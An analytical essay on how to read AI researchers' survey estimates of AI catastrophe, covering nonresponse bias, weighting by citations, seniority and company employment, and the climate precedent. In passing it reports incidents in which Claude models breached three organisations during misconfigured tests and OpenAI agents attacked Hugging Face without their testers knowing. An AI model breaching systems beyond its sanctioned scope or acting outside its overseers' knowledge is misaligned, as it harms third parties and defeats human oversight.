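More than four in ten of the 103 researchers Cybernews surveyed gave at least a 10% chance to a catastrophe caused by AI this century, according to Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?*. When ESPAI's 2023 round asked about extinction or permanent disempowerment within a hundred years, 41% gave at least a 10% chance. The similar results are weak evidence that the sampling frame doesn't matter. With only 103 people, chance alone could move the Cybernews share by nine or ten points in either direction. "Catastrophe" may also cover milder outcomes than ESPAI's question did, and the Cybernews participants answered after the attack on Hugging Face. Neither Playtech nor Alliancy reports how Cybernews found its participants or how many people declined.

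### Do worried researchers answer more often?

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the AAAI, read ESPAI's questions in 2023 and declined to take part. He told Scientific American that many of them come "from the AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". Some require respondents to assume that machines will eventually outperform people at every task, which not every researcher accepts. He thought almost any answer to those questions could support an alarming conclusion. He also doubted that most respondents carry out a careful analysis before answering, and would rather see funding for research that assesses each risk and benefit.

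If many researchers who think like Dietterich also refuse, the survey will overstate the profession's concern. But some critics take part. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, has similar objections to what he calls baseless speculation about extinction. His answers are in the data, though he later regretted taking part.

The opposite worry is that people who fear AI are especially keen to answer. AI Impacts concedes that this is probably true of AI safety researchers. A handful of people wrote to check that their safety-minded colleagues had received the invitation. But AI Impacts argues that the group is small, since only 10.3% of respondents said they had given a great deal of thought to the social effects of machines smarter than humans.

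A hypothetical example shows how much keen safety researchers could raise the mean. If all of these 10.3% were keen, worried safety researchers who put the risk at 40% on average, everyone else would have to average about 13.5% to produce the overall mean of 16.2%. If they had also answered at twice the rate of everyone else, their true share of the sampling frame would be 5.4%, and the mean without the distortion would be 14.9%. Keen safety researchers could plausibly add a point or so to the mean, but they could not account for most of it.

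AI Impacts' main defence against both kinds of bias is that people mostly don't know what the survey is about when they decide whether to open it. The 2023 invitation described the topic as "the future of AI progress" and did not mention risk, but it named some of the organisers and linked to earlier rounds, so recipients could find out more. In 2022 Grace tried invitations with different logos and affiliations, including those of two institutes known for work on existential risk, and saw no systematic effect on response rates, though she acknowledges that this was not a careful experiment.

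A vague invitation doesn't stop people from opening the questionnaire, disliking it and leaving. In 2023, 492 people opened it without answering anything. They saw at most three pages, and only the third mentioned extinction, so many probably left for other reasons. Even if all 492 had left out of scepticism and would have answered 0%, including them would have lowered the mean on the general question only from 16.2% to 13.8%.

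About 95% of people who answered at least one question finished the survey, and on average 96% of those who saw a question answered it. AI Impacts calculates the worst case, in which the 5% who dropped out and another 5% who skipped the later extinction question were the least concerned. The true median would then be at the current 45th percentile of the answers, which is still 5%. This rules out a large bias from people leaving halfway, but not from people who, like Dietterich, never started.

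The most persuasive reply is that the median for an extinction-level outcome was also 5% among respondents who had given little or very little thought to the social effects of machines smarter than humans. These people are unlikely to have spent fifteen minutes on a questionnaire out of fear of AI, so committed worriers cannot be the reason the median is as high as 5%.

This comparison removes enthusiasts from the sample but cannot add the missing sceptics. Dietterich had clearly thought about the issue, so if a hundred others like him declined, the median among people who had thought little about it would not change. A median can also hide differences, because so many respondents give the same round numbers. Those who had thought a lot about the subject gave somewhat higher answers.

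A moderate difference between respondents and non-respondents would be enough to lower the median estimate. On the long-run question, 58% of respondents gave an "extremely bad" outcome at least a 5% chance, but respondents make up only 15% of the people reached. The median for everyone reached would fall below 5% if fewer than 49% of non-respondents gave an answer that high. That share is about nine percentage points lower than among respondents, and nothing in the replies rules out such a difference.

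A 2019 survey by Zhang and colleagues gives some reason to think that worried researchers are more likely to answer ESPAI. The survey covered NeurIPS and ICML authors' views on the long-run effects of advanced AI. According to Grace and colleagues, 524 of the 2,652 people invited took part (20%), and the median probability for "extremely bad" was 2%. ESPAI's median was 5% in 2016, 2022 and 2023. If worried researchers are more likely to answer ESPAI, one would expect a survey with a higher response rate to have a lower median, as this one did. But 2% and 5% are neighbouring choices for people who answer in round numbers, and the two surveys also differed in other ways.

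In 2024, AI Impacts gave people a link to briefly explain why they declined its survey, but only twelve of the tens of thousands it had contacted responded. Two said they wanted to prevent consequences they expected from such research. The concerns were that it would help campaigns to slow AI down and that long-term risks would draw attention away from systemic problems. Each person may have had one of these concerns, or both may have had several motives. Twelve self-selected responses are not enough to establish how common such refusals are.

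A better test would be to pick a few hundred non-respondents at random and offer them far more than $50. If most of them answered, their mean would provide the missing term in the formula for the gap. AI Impacts says it could still try higher payments. It already spends around $100,000 a round on rewards, so paying $500 each to 200 people would double that cost.

### Building correction weights, and their limits

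Without such a test, an analyst can still correct for the visible differences. Each group's weight is its share of the sampling frame divided by its share of the respondents, which equals the overall response rate divided by the group's own. The ratios in the table therefore give weights of 1 / 0.69 = 1.45 for authors with at least 1,000 citations and 1 / 0.65 = 1.54 for industry staff. Everyone else's weight falls slightly below 1 to keep the average at 1. If industry staff make up a quarter of the frame, for instance, each remaining respondent gets a weight of about 0.9.

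These weights add little noise. In the same example, no weight is far from 1, so the effective sample size is about 95% of the actual sample size.

Many people belong to more than one group. If the analyst multiplied their weights, an industry researcher with 5,000 citations would count 2.2 times, which is right only if the two traits reduce response rates independently. Pollsters usually solve this by raking. They adjust the weights until the share of industry staff matches the frame, then adjust them again for the share of highly cited authors. Each adjustment slightly changes the other share, so they repeat the process until both match. For ESPAI, the target shares would be estimates, because Grace and colleagues looked up fewer than a thousand of the people they had invited.

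Weighting assumes that, within each group, the people who answered think like those who did not. When they don't, it can make the estimate worse. In the earlier example, 600 university authors put the risk at 5%, and only ten of the 400 company authors answered, each giving 15%. Weighting raised the mean from 6% to 9%. If those ten answered because they were worried, and the other 390 would have said 5%, the true mean of all 1,000 authors is 5.1%. Weighting then increased the error from 0.9 to 3.9 percentage points.

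Analysts would most like to correct for attitudes to risk, but nobody can look these up for people who did not respond. Giving more weight to the senior academics who answered increases the influence of colleagues who have similar credentials to Dietterich but were willing to take part, without recovering his own opinion.

Weighting also cannot correct for people the sampling frame leaves out, because they have no responses to weight. An analyst could use published industry authors as substitutes for the missing staff at frontier AI companies, but most of those authors work at other companies, and the rest are people whose frontier employers still let them publish. To find out what the others think, AI Impacts would have to invite them, which would require a source of names other than conference papers.

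## Publication record and seniority

Citations and career dates are public, so an analyst can look them up for nearly everyone in a sampling frame. Scientists also rely on them when they choose professors, referees and committee members. This makes them the obvious first choice for weighting respondents by credentials, but an analyst who uses them has to assume that they are related to how well a respondent judges catastrophic risk.

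### The case for citations and for long service

Researchers usually cite a paper because they have used its method, tested its claims or built on its results. Someone with thousands of citations has repeatedly picked ideas that other specialists found useful. The risk of an extinction-level outcome is partly a technical question, because it depends on how capable AI systems can become and how reliably engineers can control them. A person with good technical judgement should answer that part better. On this argument, citations are evidence of such judgement from people qualified to assess it, hardly any of whom were thinking about the extinction debate when they cited the work.

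However, a paper can collect citations for introducing a technique or a dataset, which doesn't require its authors to foresee where the field is heading. Credit is also hard to divide among co-authors. *Attention Is All You Need* introduced the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017. It has eight authors and well over 100,000 citations, and each author's citation count includes all of them. One of the eight, Aidan Gomez, was an intern at the time.

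The argument for weighting by seniority is that older researchers have seen confident forecasts fail and may be better at discounting new ones. In 1965 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a person can. Funding collapsed in the 1970s and again in the late 1980s, periods known as "AI winters", when results fell short of promises.

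Researchers have also sometimes underestimated AI progress. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) checked some forecasts from the 2016 round of ESPAI. Respondents had given even odds that AI would outperform professional testers at all Atari games by late 2033, but in March 2020 DeepMind announced a system that beat the human benchmark. Across all the milestones, respondents expected about four by January 2022 and two happened, a difference that chance could explain. A researcher might discount warnings about powerful AI because they remember Simon's prediction, or take them more seriously because they remember the Atari forecast.

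### How the measures are built and how far they overlap

The simplest measure is the total number of citations to a person's papers. The h-index is meant to reward a sustained record over a single widely cited paper. A researcher has an h-index of 20 if 20 of their papers have at least 20 citations each. The two measures are closely related. The mathematician Alexander Yong showed in 2014 that a typical h-index is about 0.54 times the square root of the citation count, which gives 5 for someone with 100 citations, 17 for 1,000 and 54 for 10,000.

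The way an analyst converts publication record into a weight affects how much each respondent counts. If weights are proportional to citations, an author with 10,000 citations counts a hundred times as much as one with 100. The ratio is about ten to one if weights are proportional to the h-index, and two to one if they are proportional to the logarithm of citations. All three schemes rank authors in nearly the same order, but the estimate would depend mainly on very different numbers of people.

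Citations and the h-index overlap heavily in Zhang and colleagues' data. The 524 respondents to their 2019 survey had fewer citations and a lower average h-index (14.4, against 19.7) than 446 people who had not replied. In a regression, which estimates the effect of each trait while holding the others fixed, a higher h-index still predicted a lower chance of responding, but the estimated effect of citations became slightly positive and was indistinguishable from zero. This often happens when two measures contain nearly the same information, so multiplying a citation weight by an h-index weight would mostly count the same thing twice.

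ESPAI invites researchers based on where they have published. Publication venue distinguishes little within the sample because all six venues are prestigious. About 58% of the 2023 participants had published at NeurIPS or ICML. When Grace and colleagues compared their forecasts with those of the other participants, the expected date of high-level machine intelligence differed by about three months. The expected date for automating all occupations differed by six years, which is small for an event that respondents placed 93 years away. The detailed comparison covers dates, not the risk of extinction.

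Seniority is commonly measured by the year a person began a doctorate or by the number of years they have spent in their field. The two can differ widely. Someone who began a doctorate on speech recognition in 1998 and switched to reinforcement learning in 2019 had, by 2023, a career of 25 years but only four years in the new area. Citation counts tend to rise with both measures because papers accumulate citations over time. The correlation is loose in AI, though, because the field has grown so fast that a recent paper can receive more citations than a lifetime of older work, as in Gomez's case.

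### Seniority in the 2023 answers

Grace and colleagues report that 57.8% of all respondents gave at least a 5% chance to an "extremely bad" long-run outcome, such as human extinction. The table gives the share in each senior group.

| Measure | Least senior threshold | Middle threshold | Most senior threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citations | 100 or more: 62.3% | 1,000 or more: 59.0% | 10,000 or more: 56.3% |
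| Doctorate begun | By 2018: 58.8% | By 2013: 58.5% | By 2003: 54.7% |
| Years in current field | 5 or more: 54.4% | 10 or more: 51.4% | 20 or more: 48.0% |

They conclude that seniority had little effect, which is fair for citations. Giving all the weight to authors with at least 10,000 citations would change the share giving 5% or more from 57.8% to 56.3%. There is no steady trend either, because authors with at least 100 citations were more likely than the average participant to give 5% or more. If they make up two-thirds of respondents, the share among authors with fewer than 100 citations must be about 49%. The least cited authors would then be the least worried, which we would not expect if peer recognition made people more sceptical of the danger.

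The pattern is clearer for years in the field. The share giving 5% or more falls at each threshold, and among people with 20 years or more it is nearly ten percentage points below the overall figure. The table understates the contrast between newcomers and veterans because its groups are nested, so a person with 25 years in the field appears in all three columns. Answers to a related question put the median respondent's time in their area at five years. If half of all participants have at least five years and 54.4% of them gave 5% or more, the figure for the newer half must be about 61%, which is 13 points above the figure for people with at least 20 years.

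A gap of that size can move the median. Slightly more than half of people with at least ten years in their field gave 5% or more, so their median is at least 5%. Slightly fewer than half of those with at least 20 years did, so their median is below 5%.

Length of service is still a poor predictor of an individual's view. Among respondents, 61% of the newer half and 54% of the longer-serving half gave a probability of at least 5%. This difference accounts for only about 0.5% of the variance in whether people reached that threshold, so almost all the disagreement is within each half.

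AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, which announces the results of the 2024 round, does not break them down by seniority.

### Could the gradient be due to chance?

The answer depends on how many people are in each group. Grace and colleagues do not give these numbers, but one can estimate them. They looked up citations and doctorate dates for the random sample of 369 respondents that they compared with non-respondents. When they divided forecasts of high-level machine intelligence into four groups by citations, the groups contained 229 people in total. About 62% of all respondents gave a usable forecast on that question, and 62% of 369 is 229, so the citation data almost certainly come from this sample. When they divided the forecasts by time in the field instead, the groups contained 208 people, which suggests that only about 340 respondents supplied that information.

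If 15% of those 340 people have at least 20 years in their field, that is 51 people, and the standard error of their 48% is seven points. A ten-point gap from the overall share is about 1.4 standard errors, and chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about one time in six. If all 2,704 people who answered the long-run question had reported their years, the same 15% would be about 400 people with a standard error of 2.5 points, and chance would be a very unlikely explanation. The three falling percentages are also weaker evidence than they look, because the groups are nested and an unusually unworried set of veterans would pull down all three.

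Grace and colleagues tested whether the traits they had looked up, including citations and when respondents began their doctorates, were related to answers about the long-run outcome. Most showed no statistically significant association. They mention gender as an exception, with women generally expecting less extreme outcomes in both directions. But with 369 people, such a test would easily miss a difference of five points. AI Impacts has published the anonymised answers, so anyone could check the group sizes and repeat the comparison for the general extinction question, which the seniority table does not cover.

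### Does experience explain it?

If the gradient is real, the explanation that best supports weighting by seniority is that long experience corrects exaggerated fears. Several findings count against this explanation.

The first difficulty is that respondents who had 20 years in their field in 2023 could have started as late as 2003, a decade or more after the second AI winter. Some began earlier, but many would never have worked through a collapse in funding. They did see neural networks go from a marginal approach to the dominant one after 2012, which might have taught them that the field can change faster than its experts expect.

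This kind of experience also has little bearing on the long-run question. Failed predictions like Simon's were about when machines would match people. Respondents had to assume that such machines would arrive, so someone who thinks they are two hundred years away could give the same answer as someone who expects them in 2030.

If veterans had learned to discount bold predictions, they should expect high-level machine intelligence later than others do. Grace and colleagues found no significant difference in expected dates by time in the field or by citations, but each group they compared had only 36 to 65 people. The difference by region was significant in a comparison of about 1,600 people, with respondents who took their first degree in Asia expecting high-level machine intelligence 11 years earlier than others. A difference that large between veterans and newcomers might well have gone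 undetected in the smaller groups.

Zhang and colleagues also found no effect of seniority on timelines. They used 289 respondents to test what predicts the year by which someone gives human-level machine intelligence a 50% chance. The estimated effect of citations was less than half its standard error. Respondents with more years since their first degree, the study's proxy for age, tended to give earlier dates, the opposite of what the argument from failed predictions would suggest, but this estimate was only about the same size as its standard error. Neither estimate is precise enough to rule out a moderate effect.

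Zhang and colleagues' most relevant evidence comes from 68 respondents to the 2016 survey who rated the long-run impact of advanced AI again in 2019. On a scale from −2 (extremely bad) to 2 (extremely good), their average rating fell by only 0.006, with a standard error of 0.092, although AI advanced rapidly in those three years. Among the 49 whose timelines could be matched, the date with even odds moved from 2062 to 2076, but the change was not statistically significant. Three years is a short time, and an average rating can stay the same while the probability of extinction changes. Even so, following the same people is a better way to study experience than comparing veterans with newcomers, who differ in many other respects.

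### Subfield, older methods and region

The ESPAI table suggests another explanation, which is that staying in one field may matter rather than the length of a career. Of people with 20 years in their current field, 48.0% give at least 5%, compared with 54.7% of people who began a doctorate by 2003, whose careers are about as long. The shares are 51.4% and 58.5% at ten years, and 54.4% and 58.8% at five. These gaps of four to seven points could again be chance, since the two rows probably come from different samples of a few hundred.

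People who stayed in their field might be less worried for two reasons. First, much of the research on large language models didn't exist in 2003, so respondents who have been in their field since then are more likely to work on older methods, such as automated planning or logical reasoning. They may be less swayed by the excitement about language models, or they may know less about the systems that cause most of the concern. Second, people who became worried may have moved to another field. A vision researcher who switched to AI safety in 2020 would have three years in the new field by the time of the survey and would count as a newcomer, however long their career.

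*What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (Michael, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022) provides some evidence that subfields differ. It reports a May and June 2022 survey of researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the branch of AI that deals with human language. According to Grace and colleagues, 36% agreed that decisions made by AI could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war. In the 2022 round of ESPAI, which began that June, 48% of respondents gave an "extremely bad" outcome at least a 10% chance. Someone who gives extinction a 10% chance would presumably call a catastrophe plausible, so NLP researchers seem to have been less concerned, by at least 12 percentage points.

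That comparison is rough because the NLP question refers to harmful decisions by AI systems and sets a limit of a century, and because only 327 of the 6,323 people in its target population took part. But if subfields can differ by 12 points, much of the tenure gradient could come from a different mix of subfields among veterans and newcomers rather than from experience. NLP researchers are also among those closest to language models, so the comparison does not support the idea that veterans worry less because they are further from these models.

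Region could also contribute to the gap between newcomers and veterans. On the extinction questions, the median was 10% among respondents who had studied in Asia and 5% among those who had studied in Europe or North America. If 45% of newcomers and 20% of veterans had studied in Asia, and studying there made respondents ten percentage points more likely to give an estimate of at least 5%, region would account for 2.5 points of the gap. The tenure figures come from the long-run question, where the median was 5% in every region, so the true contribution may be smaller.

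Comparisons between surveys are even harder to interpret. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* describes a group of forecasters as, to oversimplify, "junior AI professionals". Three-quarters of them gave more than a 10% chance to extremely bad outcomes, whereas 38% of ESPAI's 2023 respondents gave at least 10%. Epoch AI notes that the group's views are fairly common in the AI safety community, and people who hold them may be more likely to join a forecasting exercise about AI, so it would be a mistake to attribute the difference to youth.

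Weighting respondents by years in the field might therefore favor experience, but it might equally favor people who work in an older specialism or who decided not to move into safety research. An analyst who wants to use this weight should first compare veterans and newcomers within the same subfield and region, which would require a sample larger than 340 people.

### The climate precedent

The best-known attempt to rank experts by publication record in a public dispute comes from climate science. In *Expert credibility in climate change* (2010), William Anderegg and colleagues asked whether researchers who accept that human activity has caused most of the recent warming have stronger scientific credentials than those who do not.

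"Expert credibility in climate change" (2010) compiled a list of 1,372 researchers from the author lists of scientific assessments, especially the 2007 report of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), and from public statements that scientists had signed for or against the mainstream view. It classed 903 as "convinced" and 472 as "unconvinced", with three people in both groups. Using Google Scholar, it measured each person's expertise by their number of publications containing the word "climate", and their prominence by the citations to their four most cited papers on any subject.

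Unconvinced researchers made up 34% of the full list, about 10% of the 908 people with at least 20 climate publications, and 2.5% of the 200 with the most publications. The 50 most published researchers in the convinced group averaged 408 climate publications, compared with 89 for the top 50 in the unconvinced group. Anderegg and colleagues concluded that 97% to 98% of the most active climate researchers in their data supported the IPCC's main claims, and that the unconvinced had much weaker credentials.

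The most serious criticism is that the way the list was compiled guaranteed that the convinced group would contain many prolific researchers, regardless of how expertise and opinion were related across the field. The IPCC chooses authors partly for their publication records, whereas anyone can sign a petition. Anderegg and colleagues acknowledged that the list was not designed to represent all climate scientists, but argued that it probably included the strongest researchers on both sides.

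Other critics wrote to the journal. Lars Bodenstein raised the relative size of the two camps, which matters because members of the larger camp have more colleagues to cite them. Saffron O'Neill and Maxwell Boykoff objected to grouping sceptics, contrarians and deniers together. Jarle Aarstad questioned inferring truth from credibility. Anderegg and colleagues defended their approach as useful for managing risk. Some sceptics also complained that mainstream reviewers kept dissenting papers out of journals. If so, a short publication record would reflect an unpopular view rather than poor judgement.

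In a survey Peter Doran and Maggie Kendall Zimmerman reported in 2009, 82% of 3,146 Earth scientists thought human activity was a significant factor in changing global temperatures, as did 75 of the 77 climate specialists who published mainly on climate change. The specialist group is small, but the result supports Anderegg and colleagues' main finding without relying on petitions or IPCC authorship.

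The most prominent climate scientists largely agreed with one another, so a credential could identify a consensus, but the most cited AI researchers are about as divided as everyone else. This is the first reason to doubt that surveys of AI risk should copy the climate approach and listen mainly to the most published researchers. In the climate list, requiring at least 20 publications reduced the unconvinced share from 34% to 10%, and looking only at the top 200 reduced it to 2.5%. In ESPAI, the share giving at least 5% is 57.8% with no citation threshold, 62.3% with a threshold of 100 citations, 59.0% with 1,000 and 56.3% with 10,000.

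The second reason is what the publications are about. Anderegg and colleagues counted papers that mention climate, and people who write such papers have usually studied evidence relevant to whether and why the climate is changing. Counting all AI papers is more like ranking climate experts by their publications on engine design, because most AI papers present a better way to recognise images or train a model. A long list of them shows that someone can build AI systems, but almost none contain evidence about whether such systems could cause an extinction-level outcome.

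An analyst could count only publications about AI risks. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* used a similar test to select its 272 experts, who needed at least two years in a relevant role, such as one at an AI laboratory or a government AI agency, or at least three substantive research contributions in areas such as AI governance. This ties the credential to the subject, and the low threshold screens people without ranking them. But researchers often choose to write about catastrophic risk because they already think it is high, so ranking them by the number of such papers would give the most weight to the people who were most worried from the start. The problem is weaker in climate science because many researchers were drawn to the field by questions about oceans, ice or the atmosphere rather than by a view about human influence.

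Climate scientists can also check their theories against temperature records, while AI researchers have no record of extinction-level outcomes to learn from. The climate precedent therefore supports weighting by publication record only where publications provide evidence on the question and that evidence can correct mistaken opinions. AI publications meet neither condition for catastrophic risk.

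### Disagreement among the most cited researchers

Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science, for their work on deep learning, the method behind nearly all current AI. All three would rank near the top by citations or seniority, but they disagree about how dangerous AI is.

In September 2026, Hinton told the BBC that a 10% chance of AI killing all humans within a decade did not seem unreasonable, as NDTV reported. He added that "nobody knows how to estimate it", according to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*. Bengio, the most cited living computer scientist by some counts, told Canada's House of Commons in March 2026 that models that could evade human control were "on the horizon", without giving a probability. When the Wall Street Journal asked LeCun in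 October 2024 whether AI would soon threaten humanity, he called the idea "complete B.S."

LeCun spoke about 17 months before Bengio and almost two years before Hinton. Only Hinton spoke after the incidents of summer 2026, so the three were not judging the same evidence. They also answered different questions. Hinton's estimate covers only human extinction within one decade. ESPAI's general question has no time limit and includes permanent disempowerment, so his estimate for that question should be at least as high.

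Other specialists disagree too. Chivers (2026) reports in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* that Paul Christiano, who co-wrote an influential 2016 paper on AI safety, now sees "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control in the very near term. Eric Xing, a professor of machine learning at Carnegie Mellon University, doubts one commonly proposed route to extinction, in which an AI system creates a deadly virus. He told Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers* that building a virus depends on getting the order, temperature and environment right, and would more likely fail. Xing has doctorates in computer science and microbiology, and his objection draws on the microbiology. A weight based on his machine-learning citations would not reflect the expertise that makes his argument worth hearing. Hinton's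 admission is another reason to doubt such weights, since he does not claim that his technical work gives him a method for arriving at 10%.

Journalists seek out people with strong views, so we cannot infer from such public statements how opinion is distributed among eminent researchers. The statements do show that researchers with exceptional technical achievements can hold almost any view of the risk. If an analyst weights responses in proportion to citations, the estimate could therefore depend on which of the most famous researchers happened to respond.

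The result would also depend heavily on the type of average used. If two such researchers held nearly all the weight in equal shares, and one answered 10% and the other 0.01%, the weighted mean would be about 5% and the geometric mean of odds about 0.3%. Citation counts are no basis for choosing between their estimates.

Treating famous researchers as spokespeople for the field can also be misleading. Michael and colleagues asked NLP researchers to predict how their peers would answer the survey. The researchers greatly overestimated how many thought that scaling up existing methods could solve practical problems, and underestimated support for ideas from linguistics. If researchers can misjudge opinion in their own field, outsiders who rely on a few prominent voices are likely to be no more accurate.

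Capping the weights or using logarithms would prevent a few people from dominating. But such mild weights would hardly change the result, because the shares in ESPAI's citation groups are within about five percentage points of the overall share. The weights would also need evidence that they improve accuracy, and when Mark Burgman and colleagues tested experts on questions with known answers, the experts' standing was a poor guide to their performance.

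## Employment at an AI company

Researchers at companies such as OpenAI or Anthropic may have worked with a model months before its release, whereas anyone can read published papers. Employment at such a company is therefore a more plausible reason for extra weight than a long publication record, because it can give researchers early knowledge of the systems that people worry about. However, the job also comes with a salary and often shares, and it attracts people who already hold particular views about AI, both of which could skew their estimates.

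### Who counts as industry

ESPAI's published comparisons divide respondents into academia and industry. "Industry" combines staff of frontier AI companies with researchers at other firms, such as chip makers and car companies, who develop methods or smaller models for their own purposes. It also includes a much larger group who apply existing AI, for example by adapting a purchased model to detect fraud at a bank. People in the last two groups do not normally see unreleased frontier models, so the argument from inside knowledge applies only to frontier staff.

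Jobs within a frontier company differ too. Capability staff make models more powerful. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, was one of them. According to Tom's Hardware's *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'*, he had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from enormous amounts of data. Safety staff test models for dangerous behaviour and look for ways to control them. Evan Hubinger, whose estimate of more than 10% followed Coxon's resignation, leads one of Anthropic's safety teams. Policy staff deal with governments and help write the company's rules.

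A pretraining researcher learns early how much better the next model will be, a safety researcher sees which tests it failed, and a policy adviser hears what regulators are planning. Giving all employees of frontier AI companies the same extra weight would treat these kinds of knowledge as interchangeable. ESPAI probably reaches very few policy staff, because their work seldom leads to papers at technical conferences.

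### What staff learn before outsiders

Employees of an AI company can learn of incidents there before the public does. In July 2026, Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* that the breaches happened during misconfigured tests dating back to April. An employee who learned of the earliest breach when it happened would have known about it roughly three months before the public did.

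OpenAI's staff had a shorter lead over the public in the case of the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026) dates the attack to 11–13 July. Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July, but OpenAI did not work out until 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out. Insider.gr's *Bloomberg*, a Greek version of a Bloomberg article, reports that even the researchers running the test had not known.

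The details took longer to come out. OpenAI invited the research organisations METR and Redwood Research to investigate the attack. They found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files and that roughly 700 had taken part in it, as SMARTmania recounts. They published their findings on 26 August, so staff who followed the investigation could have learned the details up to five weeks before everyone else.

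Employees' head start over the public is short compared with the time it takes to publish a survey. AI Impacts published the December 2024 answers 21 months after collecting them. By then, the public had long known most of what an employee could have learned three months early.

Inside knowledge also informs only part of a catastrophe forecast. One simple way to divide the forecast is into three steps: AI becomes capable enough to cause an extinction-level outcome, its developers lose control of it, and society fails to stop the harm. The probability of catastrophe by this route is

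P(capable) × P(loss of control, if capable) × P(society fails, if both happen)

An outsider who puts these three factors at 50%, 20% and 20% multiplies them to get 2%. If a frontier employee sees internal results that make the necessary capability certain, the first factor rises to 100% and the product to 4%, so knowledge of capability alone can at most double this outsider's estimate. Reports of agents escaping from tests bear on the second factor and could raise the estimate further. But two employees with the same access who agree on the first two factors could still put the third at 1% and 50%, which would make their final estimates differ fiftyfold.

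AI companies have some evidence about how people respond to AI because they can see how customers use it. Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project told Scripps News that many people already ask AI which laboratory experiments to run. He was referring to an Anthropic report on researchers who used its model Claude for work on viruses and toxins. Usage records may show how readily people follow a model's advice, but they can't show whether a government would shut down a dangerous system in time or whether rival companies would agree to stop.

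The value of inside knowledge also depends on the question. It matters most for forecasts about the next few years, because a lead of several months is a sizeable part of that period. ESPAI's general question has no deadline. Respondents to its long-run question must assume that high-level machine intelligence arrives, so knowing early when it will arrive doesn't help them answer.

Forecasts of AI progress are consistent with this, though they don't prove it. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), run by the Forecasting Research Institute, repeatedly surveys the same experts about AI. According to Wladawsky-Berger's (2025) summary of its early results, heads of frontier companies predicted human-level AI between 2026 and 2029, while the median expert expected much slower progress. In *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research...* (2026), the institute said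 that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress. The company heads may have been more accurate about the speed of progress because they had seen more. But they also raise money from investors by promising rapid progress, so they had a reason to give early dates regardless of what they had seen.

Ordinary employees' views seem to differ less from those of other experts. When it launched LEAP in 2025, the institute reported no systematic differences between the forecasts of computer scientists, economists, industry professionals and policy professionals. If working in industry gave people much better information about AI progress, their forecasts would probably differ from the other groups'. However, the industry group is again mixed, and the finding is about AI progress rather than extinction.

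An analyst who thinks inside knowledge justifies extra weight could therefore give it to frontier AI company staff on questions about near-term capability, and ask other people about the remaining steps. Giving staff extra weight on the overall extinction question would also increase the influence of their guesses about governments, which their jobs don't specially prepare them to make unless they work on policy.

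### Pay, secrecy and marketing

Employees have reasons to play down the danger, including salary, shares, loyalty to colleagues and the discomfort of thinking that their own work could kill people. Safety staff also have reasons to overstate it, because they have a professional interest in the problem they work on being serious and may also want to advertise a powerful product.

Coxon rejected the marketing explanation. In a post that Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) reproduces, he wrote that many executives and senior researchers choose sensible-sounding words for the press but express fear in private. If so, public statements understate what insiders believe. But his evidence is what colleagues told him, and people may confide their fears mostly to someone who shares them. NDTV reported that he left before his equity had vested. Giving up that money is evidence that he was sincere, which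 makes it hard to dismiss his warning as an advertisement for the company, but it doesn't show that the warning is correct.

Hubinger made his estimate while still employed at Anthropic, and he also assured the public that the company was "trying its best", as Tom's Hardware reported. He may have said this out of loyalty or because he believed it. Readers cannot tell which, and perhaps Hubinger could not fully separate the two.

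Legal agreements can discourage employees from speaking at all. In May 2024 Vox reported that OpenAI had pressed departing staff to promise never to criticise the company or risk losing shares they had already earned. OpenAI dropped the practice after the report. The following month, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published the open letter *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. The four who still worked at OpenAI all signed anonymously.

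These pressures can lead an employee who believes the risk is 30% to say 10% to avoid trouble. They can also lead an employee to talk themselves into believing 10%, because 30% would be hard to live with. An anonymous survey would correct only the first problem, since someone who has persuaded themselves will give the same answer in private.

In medicine, experts' opinions can closely follow their financial ties. *Conflict of Interest in the Debate over Calcium-Channel Antagonists* (Stelfox et al., 1998) examined a dispute about the safety of a class of heart drugs. Among authors who defended the drugs, 96% had financial relationships with manufacturers, compared with 60% of neutral authors and 37% of critics. The money may have changed some authors' minds, or the manufacturers may have hired people who already liked the drugs.

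In the drug dispute, it was clear which opinion suited the manufacturers. But talk of danger may help an AI company when it wants to impress investors and hurt it when legislators are drafting rules. An analyst who doesn't know the direction of the bias can't correct for it by raising or lowering employees' answers.

One modest response is to disclose a respondent's interest without adjusting their estimate. Simon Fraser University's *Published p(doom) estimates, grouped by epistemic position* does this for prominent people's estimates of the risk of an AI catastrophe. It marks people who lead or co-founded frontier companies, and describes the mark as an observation about professional constraints rather than an accusation of dishonesty. Ordinary employees get no mark, even if they own valuable shares.

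Incentives can also cancel out the benefit of inside knowledge. Suppose an outsider's typical error is 10 percentage points and inside knowledge reduces an employee's to 8. If incentives add an independent error of typically 6 points, the employee's total is √(8² + 6²) = 10 points, the same as the outsider's. If incentives add more error than that, the employee should get less weight than the outsider. No one has measured how much inside knowledge reduces error or how much incentives add. Surveying more employees would not average out the error from incentives, because colleagues have similar ones.

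### Who joins and who leaves

People choose employers partly for their views about AI. Someone who fears the technology may join a frontier company to make it safer, while someone who dismisses those fears may join for interesting, well-paid work. Both would have held their opinions before seeing any unreleased model, so it would be a mistake to attribute their answers to inside knowledge.

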